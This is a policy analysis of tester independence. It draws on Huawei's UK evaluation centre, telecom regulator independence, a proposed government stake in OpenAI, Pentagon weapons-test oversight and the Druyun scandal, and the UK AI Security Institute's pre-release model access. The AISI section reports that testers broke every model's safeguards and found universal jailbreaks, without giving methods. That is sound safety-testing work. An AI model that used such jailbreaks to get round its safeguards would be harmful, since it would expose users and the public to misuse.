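The HCSEC Oversight Board told the National Security Adviser in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre was providing assurance that any risks from Huawei's equipment were under control. The board could offer only "limited assurance" in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

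One reason was that the testers couldn't show that the code they had inspected was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into a binary, the file that runs on the equipment. Huawei had been sending the centre only a subset of its source code, and its process for building the binary was not repeatable. Huawei sent all the code again, three months ahead of schedule, and by the end of 2019 the centre had matched source code to binary for eight product builds. But the matching still took a special project for each product.

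An AI tester faces a similar problem if a lab keeps adjusting a model or its filters after the test. In the worked example, the lab could give the scientists a digital fingerprint of the version it submitted, and an auditor could later compare it with the version on sale.

According to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the 2019 report was the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any national government up to then. The next report's findings were little better. During 2019 the testers found critical flaws in broadband equipment that the public could reach, and British operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to protect themselves. Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major one in the process. The NCSC then required it to rewrite the code completely.

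The NCSC blamed these defects on poor engineering, such as default passwords, weak encryption and outdated components, and did not think the Chinese state had caused any of them. This was reassuring about Huawei's motives, but any capable attacker could still use the flaws to attack the networks.

### Why the testers were candid

The Huawei centre shows that company-paid testers do not always favour the company. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by factories reported false readings on a large scale. Huawei's testers, by contrast, embarrassed their employer year after year, and the board, including its Huawei members, unanimously agreed the critical reports.

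The difference probably lies in what the testers had to lose. A factory in Gujarat could hire a more lenient auditor the next year, but Huawei could not replace its senior testers without GCHQ. Closing the centre would have endangered Huawei's sales in Britain and its efforts to win trust elsewhere. The tester's own loss from bad news, L in the model of honest reporting, was therefore small. Someone was also fairly likely to discover a hidden result, since the NCSC checked the centre's work and the phone companies received its reports directly.

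In Gujarat, engineers repeated a random sample of the readings, so the researchers could measure how often auditors lied. Nobody published a comparable check of the Huawei centre's tests. The centre's reports show that the testers disclosed many serious flaws, but not what share of flaws the testers missed or whether they ever softened a finding.

The arrangement also depended on Huawei wanting access to the British market, which the government could take away. AISI has no legal power to keep a model off the market, so a lab that stopped cooperating would not face the same loss.

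### Why candid reports did not bring lasting repairs

Huawei repaired many individual flaws, especially when the NCSC told it to, but it did not fix the way it wrote and maintained software, so new flaws kept appearing. In 2018 it promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The NCSC saw no evidence that this was more than an initial budget for unspecified work, and the board noted that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement.

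Repairs could be slow. Huawei had built its products around an old version of an operating system that would lose mainstream support before the products reached the end of their lives. The NCSC, not Huawei, noticed the problem, and another 18 months passed before work began in the networks. By December 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards. Some needed new hardware, which engineers had to install at sites across the country.

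The board could do little about the delays. It had no say over what phone companies bought, and its terms of reference excluded their commercial relationship with Huawei. It expected the companies to manage the risks themselves. The 2018 report describes an operator that installed a messaging system despite the problems the testers had found, expecting to upgrade to a version the testers could evaluate. The operator had not yet upgraded when the board reported.

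Huawei also had limited reason to reorganise its worldwide engineering for British customers. In 2013 it employed 650 people in Britain out of more than 150,000 worldwide. It was cheaper to fix the faults the British had found and carry on as before. The NCSC could not tell whether even the 5G base stations came from a global product line, as Huawei claimed. The centre had to examine five versions for four British operators.

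Replacing equipment was certain to cost the phone companies money immediately, while leaving it in place only might cause harm. The NCSC knew of no case in which anyone had exploited these flaws in Britain. The welfare ministry in the worked example would face the same choice if a flaw appeared after the helpline was running on the lab's model.

### What finally removed Huawei

In January 2020, despite two successive reports giving only limited assurance, the government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks. Six months later it reversed this decision and said operators would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. The reversal followed an NCSC review, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*,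 and the oversight board had no input.

The main change between January and July was in American policy. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's ability to obtain chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign products around different components, and British testers would have to examine them again. This had already begun after earlier American sanctions in 2019. The modified products required more hardware analysis, and the board warned that this could limit how many products the centre could examine.

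This threatened the basis of the British strategy. The government had tolerated badly made equipment, and the board could offer even limited assurance about it only because the testers understood its defects fairly well. Redesigned equipment would still be badly made, and the testers would be unfamiliar with it. Ministers were also under strong pressure from Washington and from MPs in their own party, so the technical argument may not be the whole explanation.

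The testers' work therefore had some influence on the decision, because it showed how little confidence anyone could have in Huawei's engineering. But two years of published criticism was not enough without action by a foreign government.

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 supplied much of the missing power. It required phone companies to identify and reduce security risks, and made Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, responsible for enforcing that duty. Ministers can designate a supplier as a national-security risk and direct phone companies to limit or stop their use of its equipment. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 10 per cent of its turnover, or £100,000 a day if the breach continues.

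In October 2022 the government used the Act to give 35 operators legally binding deadlines, including one to remove Huawei from the core of their networks by the end of 2023. BT narrowly missed that deadline because of some older mobile services. The deadline for removing Huawei from 5G altogether is still the end of 2027, just over a year away. Removing it from 5G is a much larger job than clearing the core, because the equipment is spread over thousands of masts.

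The long timetable meant that the testers still had work to do. In 2020, the year of the ban, they found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products, according to Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*. Huawei pointed out that the UK report also credited it with sustained progress on earlier problems. By then the centre belonged to a separate company, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021) still lists Huawei as its indirect parent.

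The Act works mainly by regulating buyers, which is useful when a supplier is abroad or uncooperative. A government could similarly ban hospitals and banks from using an AI model that had failed a security test. The ban would protect them from faults in the model but would not stop an attacker elsewhere from using the model against them.

### The rule that a regulator must not answer to an operator

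Huawei's testers had to judge their employer. Many governments had a similar conflict of interest in the 1990s, when they opened their telephone markets to competition while still owning the dominant company. The new competitors needed a fair regulator, but a ruling in their favour could cost the state money.

In 1997, 69 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to open their telecoms markets and adopted common regulatory principles, according to the Digital Regulation Platform's *Regulatory independence* (2020). The principles are in the Negotiating Group on Basic Telecommunications' *Reference Paper* (1996), which is about three pages long and has two sentences on independent regulators. A regulator must be "separate from, and not accountable to" any supplier of basic telecoms services, and its decisions and procedures must be impartial towards everyone in the market.

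The Digital Regulation Platform explains that personal ties were a problem as well as money. State telephone companies had often been part of a ministry, so the officials who would regulate them had friends and former colleagues at the companies.

The rule does not require a regulator to be independent of the government. A state can put its regulator in one ministry and its shares in the operator in another, even though both ministers sit in the same cabinet. European law went somewhat further by requiring states that own or control an operator to separate that control from regulation.

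Mexico shows why the gap matters. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada contains the same requirement of separation from suppliers (*USMCA and Telecoms*, Mexico Business News). It also forbids the regulator to hold a financial interest in an operator, but allows other parts of the government to do so. In October 2024 Mexico abolished its independent telecoms regulator by constitutional amendment and transferred its work to a new body. Opportimes (2026) sets out a complaint that the new body is open to political influence and that Mexico now favours state-owned internet providers over private American companies. Mexico could argue that its regulator still doesn't answer to any operator, even though the government, which owns some operators, now has more control over the regulator.

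### What state ownership did to prices

When a customer of a new phone company calls someone on the old monopoly's network, the new company pays the old one a fee, called the interconnect rate, for completing the call. This fee could determine whether the new company made a profit. National regulators in the EU had the final say over interconnect rates, which were supposed to reflect costs. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) used these rates to test whether governments favoured companies they owned.

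They collected data for the 15 countries then in the EU from 1997 to 2003, which gave 101 yearly observations. The average local rate was 1.07 euro cents a minute. For each country and year, they recorded how much of the old monopoly the government owned and scored the regulator's formal independence from the government from 0 to 12. The score gave up to one point for each of 12 features, such as:

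- fixed terms of office for the regulator's leaders
- funding from industry fees or consumer levies instead of the government's budget
- a role for the legislature in appointments
- adequate staff and money
- no sharing of regulatory functions with ministers

They then estimated how ownership and independence together affected the rate, controlling for changes common to all countries in a given year and for the share of people living in cities, where networks are cheaper to run. In their preferred version, the extra rate that went with full state ownership, in cents a minute, was

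2.618 − 0.344 × independence score

At an average score of about 6.5, a fully state-owned company therefore received 0.38 cents a minute more than a fully private one, over a third of the average rate. One more point of independence removed almost all of this advantage. A simpler method gave a slightly larger advantage at the average score and a weaker effect of independence:

| Regulator's independence score | Extra rate, preferred method | Extra rate, simpler method |
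| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | 1.07 cents | 0.86 cents |
| 6.5 | 0.38 cents | 0.46 cents |
| 7.5 | 0.04 cents | 0.26 cents |
| 8.5 | −0.31 cents | 0.07 cents |

The negative figure reflects the limits of fitting a straight line to the data, and doesn't mean a very independent regulator would punish a state company. Where the government owned no shares, the regulator's formal independence made no measurable difference to the rate.

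The result held in several checks. Edwards and Waverman dropped each of the 12 features in turn, excluded two extreme rates from Ireland and Portugal, and used only the first and last years. The last check had just 28 observations and gave similar estimates but weaker statistical significance.

A bigger problem is that governments chose their own rules. A country with a weak tradition of independent regulation might adopt strong formal rules to compensate. Britain, for example, scored only 5.75, although most experts considered its regulator the best model of independence in the EU. The preferred method was meant to address such problems, but it relied on a rougher version of the same score, which sorted observations into low, medium and high. If a hidden factor affected which group a country fell into, the method would not remove the bias.

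Bauer's earlier study, from 2003, also found higher rates under state ownership but no benefit from independence. It covered only one year and 15 observations, so it could easily have missed a benefit. According to Comms Business' *Telecoms watchdogs lack powers to fight monopolies*, a 2007 comparison of 19 European countries also linked state ownership to less effective regulation, though a trade association for the new competitors had commissioned the comparison. The evidence that state ownership biases regulation is therefore fairly good, while the evidence that formal independence can cancel the bias is encouraging but comes mostly from one study.

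### A government stake in OpenAI

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the American government 5 per cent of its shares. OpenAI would donate them, according to The Next Web (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also wants other leading American labs to contribute 5 per cent each to a national fund. The fund would be modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*.

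Supporters of state ownership argue that the public should share in the profits of a technology that may put many people out of work. They can point to the chipmaker Intel, in which the government took a 9.9 per cent stake in August 2025. By July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent, though other chip stocks had risen too, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). President Trump had also said he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a fund holding 50 per cent of their voting shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

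Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Axios noted that a stake would give the government a financial interest in such decisions.

In October, VandeHei and Allen described the proposal as still preliminary and likely to need approval from Congress. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic has since pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund instead.

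If the effect of state ownership is proportional to the size of the stake, as Edwards and Waverman assumed, the European results imply that a 5 per cent stake under an average regulator would have raised the interconnect rate by about 0.02 cents, or less than 2 per cent. The effect may be larger for OpenAI because far more money is involved. If news of a three-month delay to a new model cut OpenAI's value by 2 per cent, the government's stake would lose about $850 million, which is 85 times CAISI's yearly budget.

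A government with a financial interest in an industry may still regulate it strictly. The commentary *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* notes that governments tax cigarettes but control them tightly, and that Britain promoted electric cars despite its revenue from fossil fuels. The United States already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax, so it would gain from OpenAI's success without owning any shares. But a share price can fall within minutes of a regulator's announcement, and everyone can see how much the public fund has lost, whereas lost tax revenue is spread over years and hard to trace to one decision.

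A 5 per cent stake in every lab would remove the government's reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals, but the government would still have a reason to be lenient towards all of them, for example when deciding how long safety tests should take. A profit tax would raise money without giving the government shares whose price it had to worry about.

Giving the shares directly to citizens, as Elon Musk has urged Anthropic to do, would also help. OpenAI's $42.6 billion comes to about $125 for each American, so a 2 per cent fall would cost each person $2.50. Few people would write to Congress about that, but a minister or fund manager in charge of all the shares might well object to the total loss of about $850 million.

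If Congress creates a national fund, the WTO rule would be too weak to keep it separate from regulation. The rule would let one department hold the shares and another decide on releases, even if both answered to the same president. The features that Edwards and Waverman scored, especially fixed terms and funding outside the government's control, would protect the regulator better. CAISI, an office of the Commerce Department, has few of them.

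## Buying from the companies you must check: evidence from defence

A government can lose money by rejecting a company's product, even if it owns no shares in the company, when it has no other supplier. The US Department of Defense buys warships, missiles and aircraft from a handful of companies, and it also has to tell them when a weapon doesn't work. To keep those judgements impartial, it has used a test office that the buyers don't control, rules on officials who leave to work for contractors, and research centres that have inside access to the industry but may not compete with it.

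### Fewer suppliers, weaker threats

In the 1990s the United States had 51 prime contractors in aerospace and defence, the companies that contract directly with the Pentagon and hire subcontractors. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) counted five. Defense One (2022) lists them as Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Over roughly the same period, the number of companies supplying tactical missiles fell from 13 to three.

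This weakens the Pentagon's threat to walk away. Suppose a missile has a fault that would cost its maker $200 million to fix, and the contract is worth $1 billion in profit. If the maker considers only money, it will pay for the repair only if it thinks refusing carries more than a 20 per cent chance of losing the contract. It may well think so if a dozen rivals are ready to bid. But if only two rivals remain, and one is fully booked while the other would need six years to develop a missile, the maker might put the chance at 5 per cent. Its expected loss from refusing is then $50 million, so it waits for the Pentagon to pay.

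There are also few frontier AI labs, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can fall out with one of them. But moving a helpline to another lab's model might take months, while replacing a fighter aircraft takes a decade or more. A government can keep its ability to switch quickly by not building its AI systems around one lab's product.

### A tester outside the buyers' control

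Until 1983, the people buying a weapon also oversaw the tests of whether it would work in combat. *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites reports that this conflict of interest had led to weak tests and to weapons that performed badly. One example was the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

Congress also had trouble finding out how tests had gone. When GAO supported a bill to create an independent test director, it complained that the data sheets the Pentagon sent Congress left out results, conclusions and weaknesses. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

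The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is part of the Pentagon but separate from the officials who buy weapons. The armed services test weapons with typical users under realistic conditions, and DOT&E approves the test plans. Before a major weapon goes into full production, DOT&E tells the defence secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat. GAO said the office's effectiveness rests on its independence, which gives it the authority to report directly to Congress. A general who dislikes a finding can't keep it from the legislators who vote on the programme's funding. AISI has no comparable duty to report to Parliament.

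### What the tests changed

GAO looked at 13 weapons in 1997 and found that in eight cases DOT&E had obtained more testing than the service proposed, and in five it had disagreed with the service's conclusions.

One of the five was the Javelin anti-tank missile. The Army judged it suitable for combat after the first operational tests, but DOT&E disagreed. DOT&E supported another test and required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because the restraining pin and wiring harness were badly designed, and the Army redesigned the assembly. By the time the Army was planning full production, it had made more than 50 design changes since 1993. It planned to start full production in 1997 and hold the next operational test in 1998, but DOT&E insisted on testing before full production.

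A customer with no alternative can also restrict how it uses a product. The Air Force wanted to decide on full production of its C-17 transport aircraft before testing a mass parachute drop. DOT&E forced the test, which showed that turbulence behind aircraft flying in close formation could make parachutes partly deflate or collapse. The Air Force kept the C-17, but by October 1997 the Army had still not approved mass drops from a close formation. In the worked example, the welfare ministry could keep the lab's model but limit the length of conversations, if persistent users are the ones who get past the filter.

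DOT&E also reduced the testers' reliance on the supplier. When the Air Force tested a new radar system for its AWACS surveillance aircraft, DOT&E insisted that service personnel learn to run the contractor's data-extraction equipment, so the contractor no longer processed the data on its own radar. AI testers who rely on a lab's engineers to interpret odd results could likewise learn to run the lab's tools themselves.

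### What DOT&E could not stop

DOT&E has no veto. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), an early review of six weapons, found that DOT&E had some effect on testing but "minimal impact on major production decisions". In 1997, GAO was more positive about the testing but noted that DOT&E still couldn't ensure that only proven weapons went into full production.

In the 2010s, DOT&E warned that the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship was not expected to keep fighting after a serious hit. The Navy had accepted a lower standard of protection to keep the ship small and cheap, and it continued to buy more. Congress read the warnings and kept paying. DOT&E had done its job, since the law lets it inform the decision to buy but leaves that decision to others.

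The services often thought the extra tests were a poor use of time and money. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel accused DOT&E of impeding reform, and the next year the department asked Congress to narrow the office's powers, but Congress did not. The complaint is partly fair, because delaying a weapon leaves soldiers with an older one, much as slow drug reviews left patients without treatment. But GAO found that the services typically wanted less testing and were willing to accept more risk.

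As with drugs, advising early is also in tension with judging later. Involving testers early can avoid an expensive redesign, but in 1997 GAO listed DOT&E's membership of the teams working on a weapon among the trends that might make DOT&E's job harder. In December 2025, according to Warren's office, GAO criticised the Pentagon because many of its policies did not reflect the practice of involving testers early.

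### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that his memo cut the office's civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that no law required.

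Another reason may have been senior leaders' frustration with DOT&E's decision to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's $175 billion missile-defence project. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) attributes this explanation to anonymous sources, who called the decision the final provocation after long-running friction with the services. Nobody has confirmed their account publicly.

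GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the best figures on what followed:

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Weapons programmes overseen | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8, with 45 posts |
| Deputy directors | Senior executives, with standing similar to a two-star general | Lower-ranking staff who also oversee programmes |

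The ratio is only a rough guide to workload because the posts include administrative staff. But the staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of the weapons being fast-tracked to the field. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 of them.

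Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. GAO found a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is modest reassurance, since a smaller test office is also less likely to document a fault. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director gave a more positive account, writing that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing and provide independent evaluations.

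On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern has some merit, but the law requires an unclassified version that needs no distribution controls. The watchdog group POGO found that in mid-August anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the website. The removal therefore made the reports harder for voters to find but did little to keep them from a capable foreign intelligence service.

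The 1983 law protected DOT&E's existence and its right to report, but left its size to the department it criticises. Congress has since tried to fix this by requiring the secretary, in the defence act for 2026, to request enough money for the office to do its duties. Congress also asked for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, and by May 2026 DOT&E had missed the deadline. An AI tester with a statutory right to demand access to every model could still fail in the same way if a minister can remove three-quarters of its staff with a memo.

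### What Darleen Druyun did for Boeing

An independent tester can't help much if the official choosing the supplier has already picked a favourite. In 2000 Darleen Druyun, one of the Air Force's most senior buyers, asked Boeing to find jobs for her daughter and future son-in-law. Boeing created a position for the daughter and hired both that autumn. *Air Force Procurement* (Gordon, 2005), a GAO lawyer's testimony to the Senate, describes two competitions that Boeing won.

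In the first, four companies bid to modernise the electronics of the C-130 transport aircraft:

1. Druyun called the evaluators to Washington before they had finished their first review. They later referred to the meeting as the "15 September massacre". At this and later briefings she had them change ratings, often in Boeing's favour.
2. The contracting officer told staff by email to delete suggested ratings from the files, because a mismatch with the final rating would be "protest fodder".
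3. The contracting officer reopened talks with the bidders so that Boeing could fix a problem in its cost proposal. The other bidders had similar problems, but nobody raised them.
4. After Druyun's team told the cost analysts to check their figures, they lowered Boeing's estimated price and raised Lockheed Martin's.
5. The evaluators had written that one of Boeing's methods "tends to induce problems". Druyun had them replace this with "Boeing will work out details post award."

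The second competition was for a small guided bomb, and Lockheed Martin was Boeing's only rival. Lockheed was strong at hitting moving targets, which was a weakness of Boeing's. In May 2002 the Air Force dropped most of the moving-target requirements, with Druyun significantly involved. It then chose Boeing, and later began adding the requirements back to the contract without a competition.

Druyun also discussed a job for herself with Boeing while negotiating to lease 100 of its tanker aircraft. She joined the company in January 2003. Senators were already attacking the tanker deal when, that November, Boeing fired both Druyun and its chief financial officer, Michael Sears, after an internal inquiry into the job talks. Druyun at first denied favouring the company, but admitted it after failing a lie-detector test. A judge sentenced her to nine months in prison in October 2004, and Sears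 later received four months. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $615 million to settle this case and a separate one over Lockheed's documents.

### Reversing the awards

Losing bidders are supposed to enforce procurement rules, but in this case they protested only after Druyun's confession, more than three years after the C-130 award. They couldn't see the changed ratings, and staff had been told to delete some of the evidence. An AI lab's rivals would have the same difficulty if officials adjusted the safety requirements for a helpline in private meetings.

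Even then, the Air Force defended both awards. It said that Druyun had played no significant role in changing the bomb's requirements and that there was no evidence she had influenced the C-130 evaluators. GAO rejected both arguments. It held that once a senior official had admitted bias, the official's agency had to prove that the bias made no difference.

The work already done limited what GAO could recommend. The Air Force said it could hold a new competition for installing the C-130 electronics, but that doing so for the whole contract would be bad for taxpayers and national security. GAO suspected that this view was "forged in the heat of litigation" and asked for a proper analysis, but it did not recommend reopening the whole contract to competition. Four companies had wanted the job in 2001, but by 2005 the Air Force depended on the one it had chosen.

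Boeing's bomb contract was easier to correct because the Air Force had not yet added the moving-target work to it. The Air Force opened that phase, worth about $1.7 billion, to competition, according to Air Force Magazine's *Druyun Fallout Hits Major Programs* (2005), and Raytheon eventually won it. The tanker lease collapsed, but Boeing won the contract for a new tanker in 2011. The scandal sent people to prison and cost Boeing a lot of money, but the Air Force still needed companies that could build large aircraft.

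### Former officials at the contractors

Druyun broke the law. Many more officials move to contractors legally. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) matched Pentagon personnel files with tax records and found 1,718 former senior or procurement officials working at 14 large contractors in 2019. They had all left the Pentagon in the previous six years. The five primes employed 1,304 of them, about three-quarters:

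| Company | Former officials in 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Raytheon Technologies | 315 |
| Northrop Grumman | 289 |
| General Dynamics | 287 |
| Lockheed Martin | 253 |
| Boeing | 160 |

About 100,000 such officials left the Pentagon over those six years, so fewer than 2 per cent worked at these 14 companies. The count shows that an official who buys missiles can expect the missile makers to be hiring, which is the signal that worried De Chiara and Schwarz. It doesn't show that any of those hired had favoured a future employer.

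The main restrictions depend on what the official did:

- For one year, an official who held certain posts or made certain decisions on a contract worth over $10 million can't take pay from that contractor, unless the job is in a division that makes different products.
- For one or two years, depending on rank, former generals, admirals and equivalent civilians can't lobby on defence matters.
- For life, no former official may represent a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which he or she took a substantial part.

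Former officials can often still advise their new employer behind the scenes, as long as they share no inside information. The restrictions also apply only to the official's own later work, so they would not have stopped Boeing from hiring Druyun's daughter.

Enforcement is hard to judge. The Pentagon's ethics office knew of only a handful of violations by its former staff in a decade, which could mean that people obey the rules or that nobody catches those who break them. The inspector general doesn't track how many violations people allege or investigators confirm. Ten of the contractors told GAO they employed 816 former officials of this kind, but GAO found 1,149 at the same companies. No law requires contractors to keep a list of these employees. A government that wanted to know how many of its AI testers had joined labs would do better to keep its own list.

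### Research centres that give up other work

Restrictions on former officials are meant to limit closeness, but the American government also makes closeness official, with conditions attached, through federally funded research and development centres. Nonprofits or universities usually run these centres. RAND and MITRE run several, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) runs one that analyses weapons tests for DOT&E.

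Under federal purchasing rules, a centre gets much more access than an ordinary contractor, including to the government's plans and other companies' confidential data. Its agreement can last up to five years, and the sponsoring agency can renew it without a competition. In return, the centre must be free of organisational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to the sponsoring agency, and not compete with private companies for other federal work.

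The ban on competing makes IDA's access tolerable to companies. A missile maker can let IDA's analysts see why its missile failed, because IDA will never use the information to sell a competing missile.

Critics object that the arrangement protects the centres from competition. Consulting firms complain that the centres get work the firms could do, and Congress has limited how much of the centres' technical staff time the Pentagon may buy. Sponsors are supposed to review regularly whether they still need a centre, but they seldom close one.

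The conditions protect a centre's judgement from the companies it studies, but not from the department it depends on for income, which it has a reason not to upset. When Hegseth ended DOT&E's contractor support, IDA's analysts had to stop, however good their work was. IDA also managed the raw test data, so DOT&E's own staff lost access to it. GAO has asked whether the Pentagon should build its own data store.

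### Why an AI lab could not accept the same terms

An AI lab might like the access and the long agreement, but its business is selling models. If it accepted the ban on competing, it could do safety research with the government but couldn't bid to run the welfare ministry's helpline. It would also have a conflict of interest, because its own products would be among those under study. Rival labs would refuse to let it see their unreleased models.

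Companies can run a centre through a separate unit. Honeywell, which sells equipment to the government, runs Sandia National Laboratories through a subsidiary, but judging Honeywell's products is not Sandia's main work. An AI company's subsidiary that tested frontier models would constantly have to judge the products of its parent and its parent's competitors, and its staff would probably own shares in the parent.

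The terms would suit a nonprofit testing centre that sells no models. It could test models from every lab, hold the labs' confidential data, and bar its staff from paid work for any of them. However, weapons makers share data partly because the Pentagon is their main customer. The labs sell mostly to businesses and the public, so a law would probably have to require them to give the centre access. If the welfare ministry paid for the centre, the ministry could cancel the contract after an unwelcome result. The money would therefore have to come from a body that doesn't buy the models, under an agreement that ministers couldn't end within a week.

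## Testing that depends on the lab's consent: evidence from the UK and the EU

Like a nonprofit testing centre, AISI sells no models, so a lab can show it an unreleased one without helping a competitor. But no British law requires labs to give it access. In September 2026 AISI went without early access to new models from Anthropic, and reportedly from OpenAI, because the American government had asked the companies to wait. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office has been able since August 2026 to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

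### What voluntary access has produced

AISI tests models before release, tries to get past their safeguards, and tells the lab what it finds. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI highly effective and credits its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The paper also says that AISI has drawn top technical staff into government on lower salaries than companies pay, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

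OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. The testers found these weaknesses using prototypes and versions of models that the public never sees. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said its experts had broken the safeguards of every system they tested. They needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across a range of harmful requests) for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

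AISI also measures what models can do. In tests it published in May 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, according to the AI minister's statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). At that rate, if models can complete a one-hour task today, models 20 months later could complete a 16-hour task. The most recent models were well ahead of the trend.

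This is a good record for a body with no powers. But a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many the labs fixed before release, or whether any lab released a model against AISI's advice. AISI also helped some labs strengthen their safeguards, so when it reports that safeguards are improving, it is partly judging its own work.

Funding is a smaller problem for AISI than for its American counterpart. The Prime Minister's Office said the November 2026 Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but it gave no separate figure for AISI.

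### The release of Mythos 5.1

According to Computer Weekly, MPs on the Commons science committee were already worried in 2024 by reports that AISI could not get some developers' models before release, although the companies had agreed at the 2023 summit to provide this access.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and went only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. The card names METR as an outside tester of the model's ability to speed up AI research.

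*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. Anthropic explained that only a set of American organisations had the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible". It did not criticise AISI or its tests. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still collaborated closely with its partners, "including Anthropic". In the same week, AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model.

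The American government's role became clearer later that month. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI would not get these models to test either, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

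Anthropic had a strong reason to comply. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the United States had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which in effect banned foreign users from both. AISI could not threaten the company with anything comparable. British officials feared that only the United States would end up reviewing frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

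The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The disruption had lasted nearly six weeks.

The episode suggests that a lab's goodwill isn't enough to secure access. AISI could have had excellent relations with Anthropic and still have lost access to the model, because another government had more power over the company. The episode is poor evidence that labs punish testers for bad news, since nobody has shown that Anthropic was retaliating.

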